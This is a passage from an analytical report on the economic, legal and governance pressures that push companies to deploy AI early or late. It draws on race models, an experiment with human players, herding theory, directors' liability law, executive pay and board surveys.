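*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what is known about safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can sometimes slow down without government intervention. When they are level, both can pause if the gap between their technology and safety knowledge is small enough, but beyond a certain gap they race. A race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

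*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model with a similar set-up by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms race permanently when risk is low but not when it is high. This matches the example of the two insurers, who pilot voluntarily once their share of the harm is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

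These models only partly apply to companies that use AI rather than develop it. A disaster that would end both firms' profits gives each a reason to care about the other's safety. But one insurer's wrongful claim denials mostly hurt its own policyholders and may even send customers to its rival. The insurers would share a risk if a scandal at one led a regulator to restrict them all.

### An experiment with people

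Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

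A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, and each Unsafe choice made this more likely. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

From these rules one can calculate what players would earn on average if each made the same choice in every round.

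| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who both raced did slightly better than two who didn't. At 60% and 90%, two who raced did much worse. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, and a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the race against someone who always chose Safe. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum risk, that one choice carried a 10% risk and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

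From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but this did not happen. Participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

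In a further analysis, the researchers found that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect of being further ahead was in the opposite direction.

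The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The three groups took part at different times, and their share of South Africans ranged from 23% to 69%, which complicates comparisons between them. Most importantly for companies, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it (s = 1 in the terms used above). Players still took large risks with their own earnings, but the experiment didn't test what they would have done with other people's.

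### Herding

Participants who copied an opponent had nothing to learn from it, because they already knew the payoffs and risks from the instructions. A company choosing an AI system knows much less, and may treat a rival's decision to adopt as evidence that the system works, which is a form of herding. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how sensible people can come to ignore their own information and copy others.

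Suppose a claims system is equally likely to be good or bad, and insurers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each runs a private trial that is right 70% of the time. Each sees earlier insurers' decisions but not their trial results, and follows its own trial if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first two insurers get favourable results and adopt the system. The third gets an unfavourable result, but it can work out that the first two trials were favourable. Its own result cancels only one of them, so it still puts the chance that the system is good at 70% and adopts it. The fourth insurer knows that the third would have adopted the system whatever its trial had found, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third. Soon 50 insurers may be using the system because the first two trials were favourable.

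With these figures, the industry will eventually settle on a bad system about 16% of the time. It will reject a good one just as often, since two early refusals influence later firms as strongly as two early adoptions. Herding can therefore lead firms to deploy too early or wait too long.

Herding differs from a race because a rival's adoption misleads the insurer but doesn't otherwise harm it. It also has a different remedy, which is for early adopters to publish their error rates so that the third insurer could weigh the actual results. A survey of how many companies use AI can't replace those figures, because it counts decisions to adopt, many of which may rest on the same few trials. Competition makes the problem worse by giving companies a reason to hide their failures.

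The 1992 theory explains how herding can happen, but it doesn't show that herding explains the spread of AI. Companies that adopt a system at about the same time may all have tested it well, or may be responding to the same price cut.

### Simulated companies

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) drew on the theory of herding to design a simulated economy in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decide for each of 300 invented companies whether to use AI, which of up to three visible vendors to buy it from, and whether to insure against the losses it might cause. Each company could see how many of its neighbours in a network had adopted AI. The researchers ran the economy for 300 simulated days with insurance and without it, and repeated the comparison three times.

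| Average result after 300 days | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt companies | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Index of total capital | 101.85 | 103.86 |

Insurance mainly made companies adopt AI sooner. It raised adoption by an average of 26 to 30 percentage points over each run, but the difference had shrunk to about 9 points by the end. Companies with more AI users among their neighbours also rated adoption more highly.

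Part of this follows from the simulation's design, because Yuan and colleagues chose how much AI raised productivity, how large the losses were and how far insurance calmed a company's "panic" after an accident. They also held moral hazard constant, so the simulation doesn't test whether insured companies become less careful. Insurance preserves a company's reason to pilot AI if premiums rise when it skips its tests. Otherwise, insurance encourages the company to deploy too early by lowering the share of harm it bears. The results concern the companies' solvency and capital, so they can't show whether faster adoption was good for customers.

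A more basic problem is that language models may not behave like companies, or even like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A researcher could therefore make a simulated industry look cautious or reckless by changing the model.

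Even a model with a realistic average can be a poor substitute for human players. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but about half of its races fitted none of the common patterns of play. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into 11 patterns. The human players' races covered all 11, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two.

Some models also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the model that Yuan and colleagues used. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. A newer or larger model might do much better, but a plausible decision is not evidence that a model has weighed the costs and benefits. A simulated company also lacks the budgets, committees and managers' careers that affect a real one. Such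 simulations are better for finding ideas to test than for predicting when companies will adopt AI.

### What experts say about competitive pressure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. These experts rated the severity of 24 risks, but each rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

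"Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity of any risk, at 3.49 out of 5. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk.

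These figures are weak evidence about an insurer choosing a claims agent, because Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or state-like actors. Only 68 of the experts claimed expertise in it, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The drop from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the specialists think the pressure can be reduced, but Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the countermeasures, so different experts may have imagined different ones.

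Saeri and colleagues explain that a developer that slows down for safety pays for this itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This explanation applies to ordinary companies more readily than the researchers' numbers do. The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make those who create a risk pay more of its cost.

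### What can slow a race down

Race models may exaggerate the pressure on most companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume the winner takes everything, and that AI development need not be an arms race if markets and institutions favour cooperation. Its examples include shared safety tests and a proposal to spread extraordinary AI profits more widely. Insurance is far from a winner-takes-all market. Customers can return at their next renewal, so an insurer that finishes six months behind a competitor may lose little.

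Customers can also punish failures. If wrongful denials drive policyholders away, the insurer bears more of the harm it causes. If its share rises from 30% to 60%, the most harm it would accept falls from 0.80 to 0.40. But customers can only punish failures they notice. A family that trusts a wrongful denial won't leave because of it, and someone who was never a customer has no business to take away. Publicity can also make the punishment too heavy. If a notorious error cost the insurer one and a half times the harm done, the insurer would pilot whenever the harm exceeded 0.16, even though society would accept up to 0.241.

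A company that tests its system first may attract customers by showing that the system is reliable. If piloting gains the insurer business worth 0.1 instead of losing it business worth 0.1, the delay cost becomes −0.1 and the insurer's limit falls to 0.47. Piloting is more likely to win business where buyers can check quality before they sign, as a hospital with its own specialists might. Households choosing home insurance can see the price but may not learn how well the insurer handles claims until a storm damages their home.

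Late movers can also learn from early ones. If the insurer would learn from a rival's mistakes which roofs the system misreads, piloting or waiting becomes more valuable and g shrinks. With g at 0.1, the insurer's limit is 0.33. The same effect can make an industry adopt AI too slowly, because competitors can learn from the first company to try a system without sharing the cost. Each company may then wait for another to go first, even when a trial would benefit them all.

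Liability changes s directly by making the company pay for harm to others. The table gives the insurer's limit under different combinations. In every combination, g is 0.241 and the delay cost goes entirely to rivals, so the social limit is also 0.241.

| Share of harm the insurer bears | No delay cost | Delay cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

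Full liability closes the gap between the insurer's limit and society's only when there is no delay cost. With a delay cost of 0.1, the insurer would have to pay about 141% of the harm to close it. A fine on top of compensation could make up the difference, but to set it correctly a regulator would need to know how much business the insurer expected to lose by waiting. Full liability could also deter a company from deploying useful systems if it pays for every harm but earns nothing from the benefits to others. A hospital in that position might keep an old diagnostic method that injures more patients than the new one would.

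## What executives and directors personally stand to lose

Making a company pay for more of the harm it causes will change its decisions only if the people in charge are personally affected. A chief executive bears a small part of the company's losses, and some of what she stands to gain or lose does not appear in its accounts.

Suppose that launching the claims agent now would cost the insurer $7 million more than piloting it first. The insurer is worth $5 billion, and its chief executive owns $20 million of its shares. If the share price falls in proportion, she loses $28,000. But if 5% of her $2 million bonus depends on launching this year, piloting costs her $100,000, so she is better off launching now.

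Her interests can also favour delay. Suppose launching would instead earn the insurer an extra $7 million, and her bonus doesn't depend on it. Her shares would gain $28,000. If keeping her job is worth $10 million to her, a 0.3% chance of dismissal over a botched launch outweighs that gain.

### Directors' duties

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts shape much of the law on directors' duties. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted loyally and in good faith, and it won't overrule a decision merely because it turned out badly. Delaware also lets companies waive directors' liability for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

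The rule protects boards that move slowly as well as those that move hastily. The law firm Fenwick warns in *AI in the Boardroom* that a board that pays no attention to AI could be failing in its duty to inform itself, but adds that courts rarely second-guess strategy unless there is gross negligence. A board that studied the claims agent and turned it down would have little to fear, and one that approved it too early and lost money would be about as safe, provided it had informed itself and broken no law.

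Directors also have a duty of oversight. Under the 1996 Caremark case, they can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it (Matera, 2026, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In either case shareholders must show bad faith, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

Since Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), courts have looked harder at how a board monitors the risks most critical to its business. In that case, an ice cream maker's board had no regular process for hearing about food safety before contaminated products killed three people. The McDonald's case (2023) extended directors' oversight duty to officers within their own areas, so the insurer's head of claims, as well as its directors, could be sued for breaching it.

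These suits are still hard to win. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Boeing's board had ignored warnings before a door plug blew out of an aircraft in flight. The board had received detailed updates on safety and manufacturing, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, 2026). The court did not treat the number of updates as evidence of bad faith, agreeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The three lawyers work for a firm that represents Boeing, so they have reason to stress how strongly the law protects directors. But an earlier suit over safety at Boeing ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

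Directors therefore have a stronger reason under oversight law to ask for reports about an AI system than to postpone it. If they regularly receive error rates and respond to them, they are fairly safe from liability even if the launch was premature. They have no equivalent duty to avoid delay, because losing customers to a faster rival is an ordinary business risk. The law slightly favours caution where a system might break the law or injure people, and otherwise favours neither launching too early nor waiting too long.

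### Directors in court over AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No court seems to have held a director liable for adopting AI too slowly, either.

A pending case against directors and officers of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, may test the law on careless deployment. A Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension system are suing on the company's behalf. In Cohen Milstein's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth cut off rehabilitation for elderly and disabled members in line with an algorithm's predictions. They say that members who appealed won 99.7% of the time, and that the company's leaders were counting on most members never appealing.

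No court has tested these allegations yet, and the algorithm is only one part of a 224-page complaint that also covers Medicare billing and a huge data breach. The 99.7% figure is not the error rate for all denials, because members with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. To win the oversight claim, the shareholders must show that the directors knew of the problem and consciously ignored it. They allege that the board learned of government findings and press investigations but changed nothing.

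The complaint also describes how executives could profit from conduct that later hurts their company. It alleges that three of them sold more than $237 million of shares while the alleged misconduct was supporting the price. An executive who sells before the harm comes to light loses much less from a premature deployment than a shareholder who holds on to the stock.

Shareholders have also sued the directors of Microsoft and Adobe over copyrighted material that the companies allegedly used to develop AI. These suits are less relevant to a company that buys its AI. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the Adobe suit also faces "formidable defenses", including the business judgment rule.

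### Liability for what a company says about AI

Investors sue much more often over what companies say about AI than over how they use it. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) counts 51 AI-related shareholder suits in the United States from 2020 through 2025. Investors alleged AI washing, or exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much it contributes, in 33 suits. They alleged that the company had hidden risks or limitations in 18, and that an algorithm had failed in only six. Some suits fell into more than one group.

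Few of these suits have cost companies much so far. In a Law360 (2025) analysis of nine early rulings on whether such suits could go ahead, Shah and colleagues report that judges threw out at least part of every case. Eight cases had settled by the end of January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for shareholder suits in general. One of the eight, against the self-driving truck company TuSimple, settled for $189 million. Companies and their insurers usually pay such settlements, so executives seldom lose their own money.

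Fraud charges are a more serious threat to individuals. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes Kubient, an advertising company whose former chief executive allegedly fabricated results for its AI product. The executive pleaded guilty in a related accounting fraud case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly bought goods automatically, when contractors were placing the orders by hand. He had pleaded not guilty as of June 2026.

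Executives at large companies have less to fear from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that the SEC had brought 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all of them small.

The law on AI washing can still affect when a company deploys. Suppose the insurer's chief executive has told investors that AI will handle half of all claims by December. If the agent isn't ready in November, she can correct the forecast and accept a fall in the share price, or launch anyway. Fear of a lawsuit over a missed promise could push her to launch too early, although it might also have stopped her from making the promise.

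A suit against the software company ZoomInfo comes closest to blaming executives for falling behind. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026) reports that investors allege the company failed to disclose that AI was damaging its older business, as customers moved to other pricing models and built their own sales tools. The investors accept that ZoomInfo's AI products were real. Even if they win, the lesson for executives will be to disclose such problems sooner rather than to adopt AI.

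### When the company answers for its AI

A company that uses AI can be liable for harm even if its directors aren't. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer bought full-price tickets because the airline's chatbot had wrongly stated that he could claim a bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

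The sum is trivial for an airline, and most people wouldn't go to a tribunal to recover it. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers this way and ten brought claims, the airline would pay for only about 1% of the harm.

A company may be liable even if an employee approves the system's output. Courthouse News reports that a US federal judge let policyholders proceed with some of their claims over an algorithm that the health insurer Cigna used to deny payment. Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that letting the algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" did not meet this requirement. An insurer that relies on quick approvals to cut costs may therefore face a legal risk that its business case leaves out.

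### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that use AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the new dates:

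| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency rules for new chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

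The amendment also weakened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The insurer's storm-claims agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules in any case, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

The postponement lowers the cost of complying for companies that the rules do cover if they deploy early. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system in the December 2027 group that is already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. This seems to reward rushing, though more for suppliers than for their customers. Cooley adds that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a customer may be able to buy the same unchanged product after the deadline.

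Keeping the exemption may also mean that the customer misses later improvements, if the supplier can't change the design substantially without triggering the new duties. In Tewari's model, missing later improvements favours piloting first.

### Pay

Few companies tie executives' pay directly to AI. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 US companies' annual statements to shareholders from 2026 and found that only 58, or about 2%, included AI in executive incentives (Haggerty, 2026, *AI in Incentive Plans*). Of those 58, 12% had an explicit AI measure, 60% included AI within broader goals, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

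Tying executive pay to AI is more common among the largest companies. The consultancy Mercer (2026) looked at 145 S&P 500 companies that filed their statements early in the year. It found AI measures in the annual bonus plans of 14% and the long-term plans of 2%. A fifth of the companies with such measures measured only sales of AI products, which have no bearing on how soon a company adopts AI in its own work.

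Where these incentives exist, they mostly favour early deployment. Haggerty found that most of the 58 companies reward adoption and preparation more than financial results, and he warns that executives can meet a deployment target with a tool that hardly anyone uses. One industrial company replaced the environmental and social goals in its bonus plan with AI adoption, weighted at roughly 5%. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as a Performance Metric*, Ralph Lauren announced a similar change for its 2026 fiscal year, replacing citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones. Such changes may strengthen the incentive to launch while removing one of the few parts of an executive's pay that reflected effects on people outside the company.

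AI goals don't have to reward speed. One company in Haggerty's review judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks. The insurer could likewise pay its head of claims for finishing a pilot and reporting the error rate, whether or not the agent is deployed.

Ordinary bonuses may have the opposite effect. Most depend on profit or other annual financial results, while AI often costs money before it earns any. A chief executive who expects the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found in American factories might postpone a good project until after the bonus is settled. Since far more companies use financial targets than AI targets, executive pay as a whole could favour delay. But profit targets also reward a hasty launch that cuts wage costs this year, even if it leads to lawsuits three years later.

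Some companies judge ordinary staff by their use of AI as well. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that performance reviews would include questions about their AI use. A claims assessor under such a rule has reason to use an AI tool even on files where it saves no time or makes mistakes.

### Jobs

Many chief executives say their jobs depend on AI, but most of the surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice. Two are from Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses and has the polling firm Harris Poll run its surveys. Fortune (2025) reported the first Dataiku survey, and Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) covers the second. *AI Radar 2026* (2026) comes from BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

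| Survey | Sponsor | Chief executives | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, 2025 | AI vendor | 500 in Europe and the US | They could lose their job within two years without measurable business gains from AI | 74% |
| Dataiku, 2026 | AI vendor | 900 in eight countries | They would stake their job on delivering results from AI | 87% |
| BCG, 2026 | Consultancy | 640 | Their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026" | 50% |

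The wording of the survey questions affects what the answers show. An executive who would stake her job on AI may be expressing confidence more than fear. BCG asked about getting AI "right", which could include refusing a bad project. The 2025 Dataiku question refers to gains, so it could also cover a chief executive who loses her job for launching a system that fails. The short deadlines do suggest pressure for quick results, which makes a long pilot less attractive. In the 2026 Dataiku survey, 81% said their job would be at risk by the end of the year, according to Frontier Enterprise's *6 in 7 Singapore CEOs say AI could cost them their job* (2026).

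Other findings from BCG suggest that the fear is weaker than these figures imply. Michelman's *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* (2026) reports that AI was not a primary cause of stress among chief executives. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, more than half of the chief executives wanted their boards to better understand how AI hype differs from reality. This is consistent with boards pushing executives to move too fast, but executives with disappointing results might also give this answer.

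None of these surveys counts the chief executives who lost their jobs over AI, but fear of losing a job can affect a decision even if it is unfounded. If every rival has bought an AI agent to handle claims, a chief executive whose agent fails can point out that the whole industry made the same mistake, while one who waited and lost customers has nobody to share the blame with. Before most rivals have adopted AI, the same reasoning favours waiting.

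### Share prices

Share prices affect executives through the shares they own and the boards that judge them. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, the shares of the more exposed companies outperformed those of the less exposed by about 0.4% a day. Investors were responding to what AI might do for these companies rather than to anything the companies had done with it. This could encourage an executive to announce AI projects early, but the study doesn't show that an announcement would raise the share price.

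A company's share price can fall sharply when AI threatens its business. ZoomInfo's shares dropped by about 33% after it lowered its forecast in May 2026, according to the investors' complaint. The company had already adopted AI, so late adoption alone does not explain the fall.

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that investors filed 15 AI-related suits in those six months, 13% of the main category of shareholder suits. The companies they sued lost $385 billion in market value when the alleged problems came out, 73% of the total for all such suits. These figures can't show how investors usually react to AI news, because shareholders rarely sue unless the price has fallen a long way. They also combine suits over failed AI, exaggerated claims about AI and competition from AI, so they don't show whether investors punish companies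 more for adopting AI too quickly than for adopting it too slowly.

### Insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for legal defence and settlements when people sue a company's leaders. Companies often promise to cover these costs as well. In a survey of 975 senior decision makers by the insurance broker Willis and the law firm Reed Smith, 62% of organisations did so to the fullest extent the law allows (WTW, 2026). With both kinds of protection, a director may have little personal money at risk, whether the company errs by not adopting AI or by deploying it harmfully.

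In the same survey, 56% of respondents rated AI a very or extremely important risk to directors and officers. The main concerns were errors and misinformation produced by AI (50%), fraud that uses AI (40%) and a strategic failure to adopt AI (38%). Respondents thus worried somewhat more about AI's mistakes than about failing to adopt it. Only 15% picked misrepresenting what AI can do, as The Global Legal Post's *Directors and officers increasingly worried about geopolitical liability insurance risk* notes, although this is the most common claim in AI-related shareholder suits. The survey measures what people worry about, which can differ a good deal from what they are likely to pay for. Willis also sells directors' and officers' liability insurance.

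Insurers have begun to worry about "silent AI", meaning AI losses that fall under policies written without AI in mind. The D&O Diary (2026) gives the suit against Microsoft's directors as an example. An insurer can avoid covering such losses by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Because they are optional, one insurer's policy may cover a loss that another's excludes.

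An uninsured harm can make a company more careful. In the previous section's condition, a company deploys early if g + c > sh, where s is the share of the extra harm it bears. Suppose a liability policy pays a share i of that cost, and the premium is the same whether or not the company runs a pilot. The condition becomes

g + c > s(1 − i)h.

With g at 0.241, no delay cost and s at 30%, the most harm the company will accept depends on its cover:

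| Share of the company's cost that insurance pays | Most harm the company will accept |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.02 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| None | 0.80 |

An exclusion that ended the 80% cover would cut the limit by four fifths but leave it well above the social limit of 0.241.

Insurance exclusions work less well on companies that couldn't pay for the harm anyway. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than $5 million, whether its agent causes $10 million of harm or $100 million. Without insurance, it has little reason to prevent the larger disaster, and its victims may get almost nothing. If an insurer offered cover only after a successful pilot, the start-up would have a better reason to test its agent, and there would be money to compensate the people the agent harmed.

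Directors might respond more strongly than their companies if an exclusion applied to their own D&O policy. A director who could lose her savings over a claims agent, and would earn nothing extra if it succeeded, has good reason to vote against it even if it would benefit the insurer and its customers.

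## What boards are told and what companies tell investors

A director who votes on the claims agent has probably never used it. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes directors as part-time overseers who meet periodically and "rely heavily on the information presented to them". Managers supply most of that information, and some of them want the agent deployed. Investors know even less and depend on the annual report, which companies write with lawsuits in mind.

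### What worries directors

In its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), PwC asked directors of US public companies to choose up to three AI risks that most concerned them. Of the 561 who answered, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% chose significant investment without clear returns, and 35% chose overreliance on AI that weakens human judgement.

All three are risks of using AI. The second can be a sign of privately premature deployment, because the company spends heavily before it knows whether AI will be profitable. A reader might conclude that directors worry more about adopting AI too early than too late.

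A year earlier, directors seemed to have the opposite fear, that their companies would fall behind on AI. In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 43% of 567 directors named "keeping pace" with AI developments as their top concern about AI at their company. Using AI responsibly came second at 22%, followed by cybersecurity, privacy and similar risks at 19%.

PwC changed its question between 2025 and 2026, so the different answers may not mean that directors changed their minds. Directors could name only one concern in 2025 but three in 2026, so a director whose main worry was falling behind could now also choose cybersecurity. In 2026 PwC also asked about risks "from a board oversight perspective", which may have made directors think of accidents and controls.

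"Keeping pace" is also ambiguous, since directors could mean that their company is losing ground to rivals or that they can't follow what AI now does. PwC treats the answer as evidence of a knowledge gap, and another result from the same survey supports that reading. When PwC asked which external factor was most likely to impede the company's strategy over the next 12 months, only 7% of directors chose rapid technological change and 15% chose competitive pressure. Regulation and trade policy both scored higher. If 43% of directors had expected rivals with better AI to overtake them soon, more would probably have chosen technological change or competitive pressure. They may still have feared losing ground over a longer period.

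Jaeger (2026) reports a similar worry in the accounting firm BDO's *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, in which boards expect keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. This answer is also ambiguous, because keeping pace could mean understanding AI or adopting it. A board that doesn't understand AI needs training or better advice, while a company that is losing customers may need the AI itself.

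### What worries executives

Chief executives seem more worried about moving too slowly. In the PwC survey described earlier, 42% said their top concern was whether they were transforming fast enough to keep up with technology, according to BizTechReports' *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five year low* (2026). The next two concerns, the company's ability to innovate and its long-term viability, each scored 29%. In announcing its *2026 Global CEO Survey* (2026), PwC called the instinct to slow down understandable but "also risky".

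Some executives think their boards are too slow. Cooley's *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management* describes a survey in which 35% of executives complained that boards responded slowly to emerging risks and opportunities, and 34% complained that boards failed to keep pace with digital transformation. Because the first complaint covers both risks and opportunities, some of these executives may have wanted their boards to respond sooner to risks.

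The fullest data on both worries come from a survey of 1,735 executives in eight regions, which North Carolina State University ran in autumn 2025 with the accountants' bodies AICPA and CIMA. *Executive Insights on AI Strategy, Risks, and Readiness*, from the university's ERM Initiative, reports that 46% classed AI as a major or top-ten risk. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were more worried about using AI badly or about not using it at all.

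The answers from 453 early adopters are more informative:

| | Early adopters | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a major or top-ten risk | 69% | 46% |
| AI risks get attention from executives or the board | 65% | 30% |
| AI already gives a strategic advantage | 73% | |
| Competitors may outpace them through AI | 54% | |

More than half of the companies that adopted AI early still feared being outpaced. Only 33% of financial services companies shared this fear, and that level was described as elevated, so the average across all industries was presumably lower still. Adopting AI therefore doesn't seem to relieve the fear of falling behind. It may increase it, if using AI shows a company how much a rival could do with it. Alternatively, companies that already feared their competitors may have been quicker to adopt AI.

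The 73% who reported an advantage were judging their own projects, and studies that measured returns have found more mixed results. An advantage is also relative, since early adopters who are all ahead of companies without AI can't all be ahead of one another.

If the 453 early adopters are part of the 1,735, only about 18% of the other organisations give AI risks executive or board-level attention. Those other organisations still have most of their decisions about AI to make. A company may already have committed itself to using AI before the subject reaches the board's agenda.

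### Which information reaches the board

Directors say management informs them about equally well about AI's risks and its opportunities. A large imbalance in either direction could bias a board's decisions. In PwC's 2025 survey, 67% said they got at least somewhat sufficient information from management about how the company handled AI's risks, and 69% said the same about its plans for AI's opportunities. Only about a fifth strongly agreed that the information was sufficient on either topic.

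A board can receive plenty of information about the risk of not adopting AI and the harms of deploying it, yet still be unable to compare them, especially if different people consider each. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the full board oversees AI strategy while the audit committee reviews AI risks in the ERM process. At the insurer, the audit committee would read about wrongful denials, and the full board would read about customers leaving for faster rivals. Even if both reports were accurate, neither would help a director decide whether a six-month pilot was worth the lost business.

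Guidance for boards also tends to leave out the risk of not adopting AI. NC State's ERM Initiative wrote questions for leaders on the three categories of AI risk in its 2026 survey with Protiviti. One is whether the company has clear criteria for scaling up or retiring an AI tool, but none is about what the company would lose by not having the tool.

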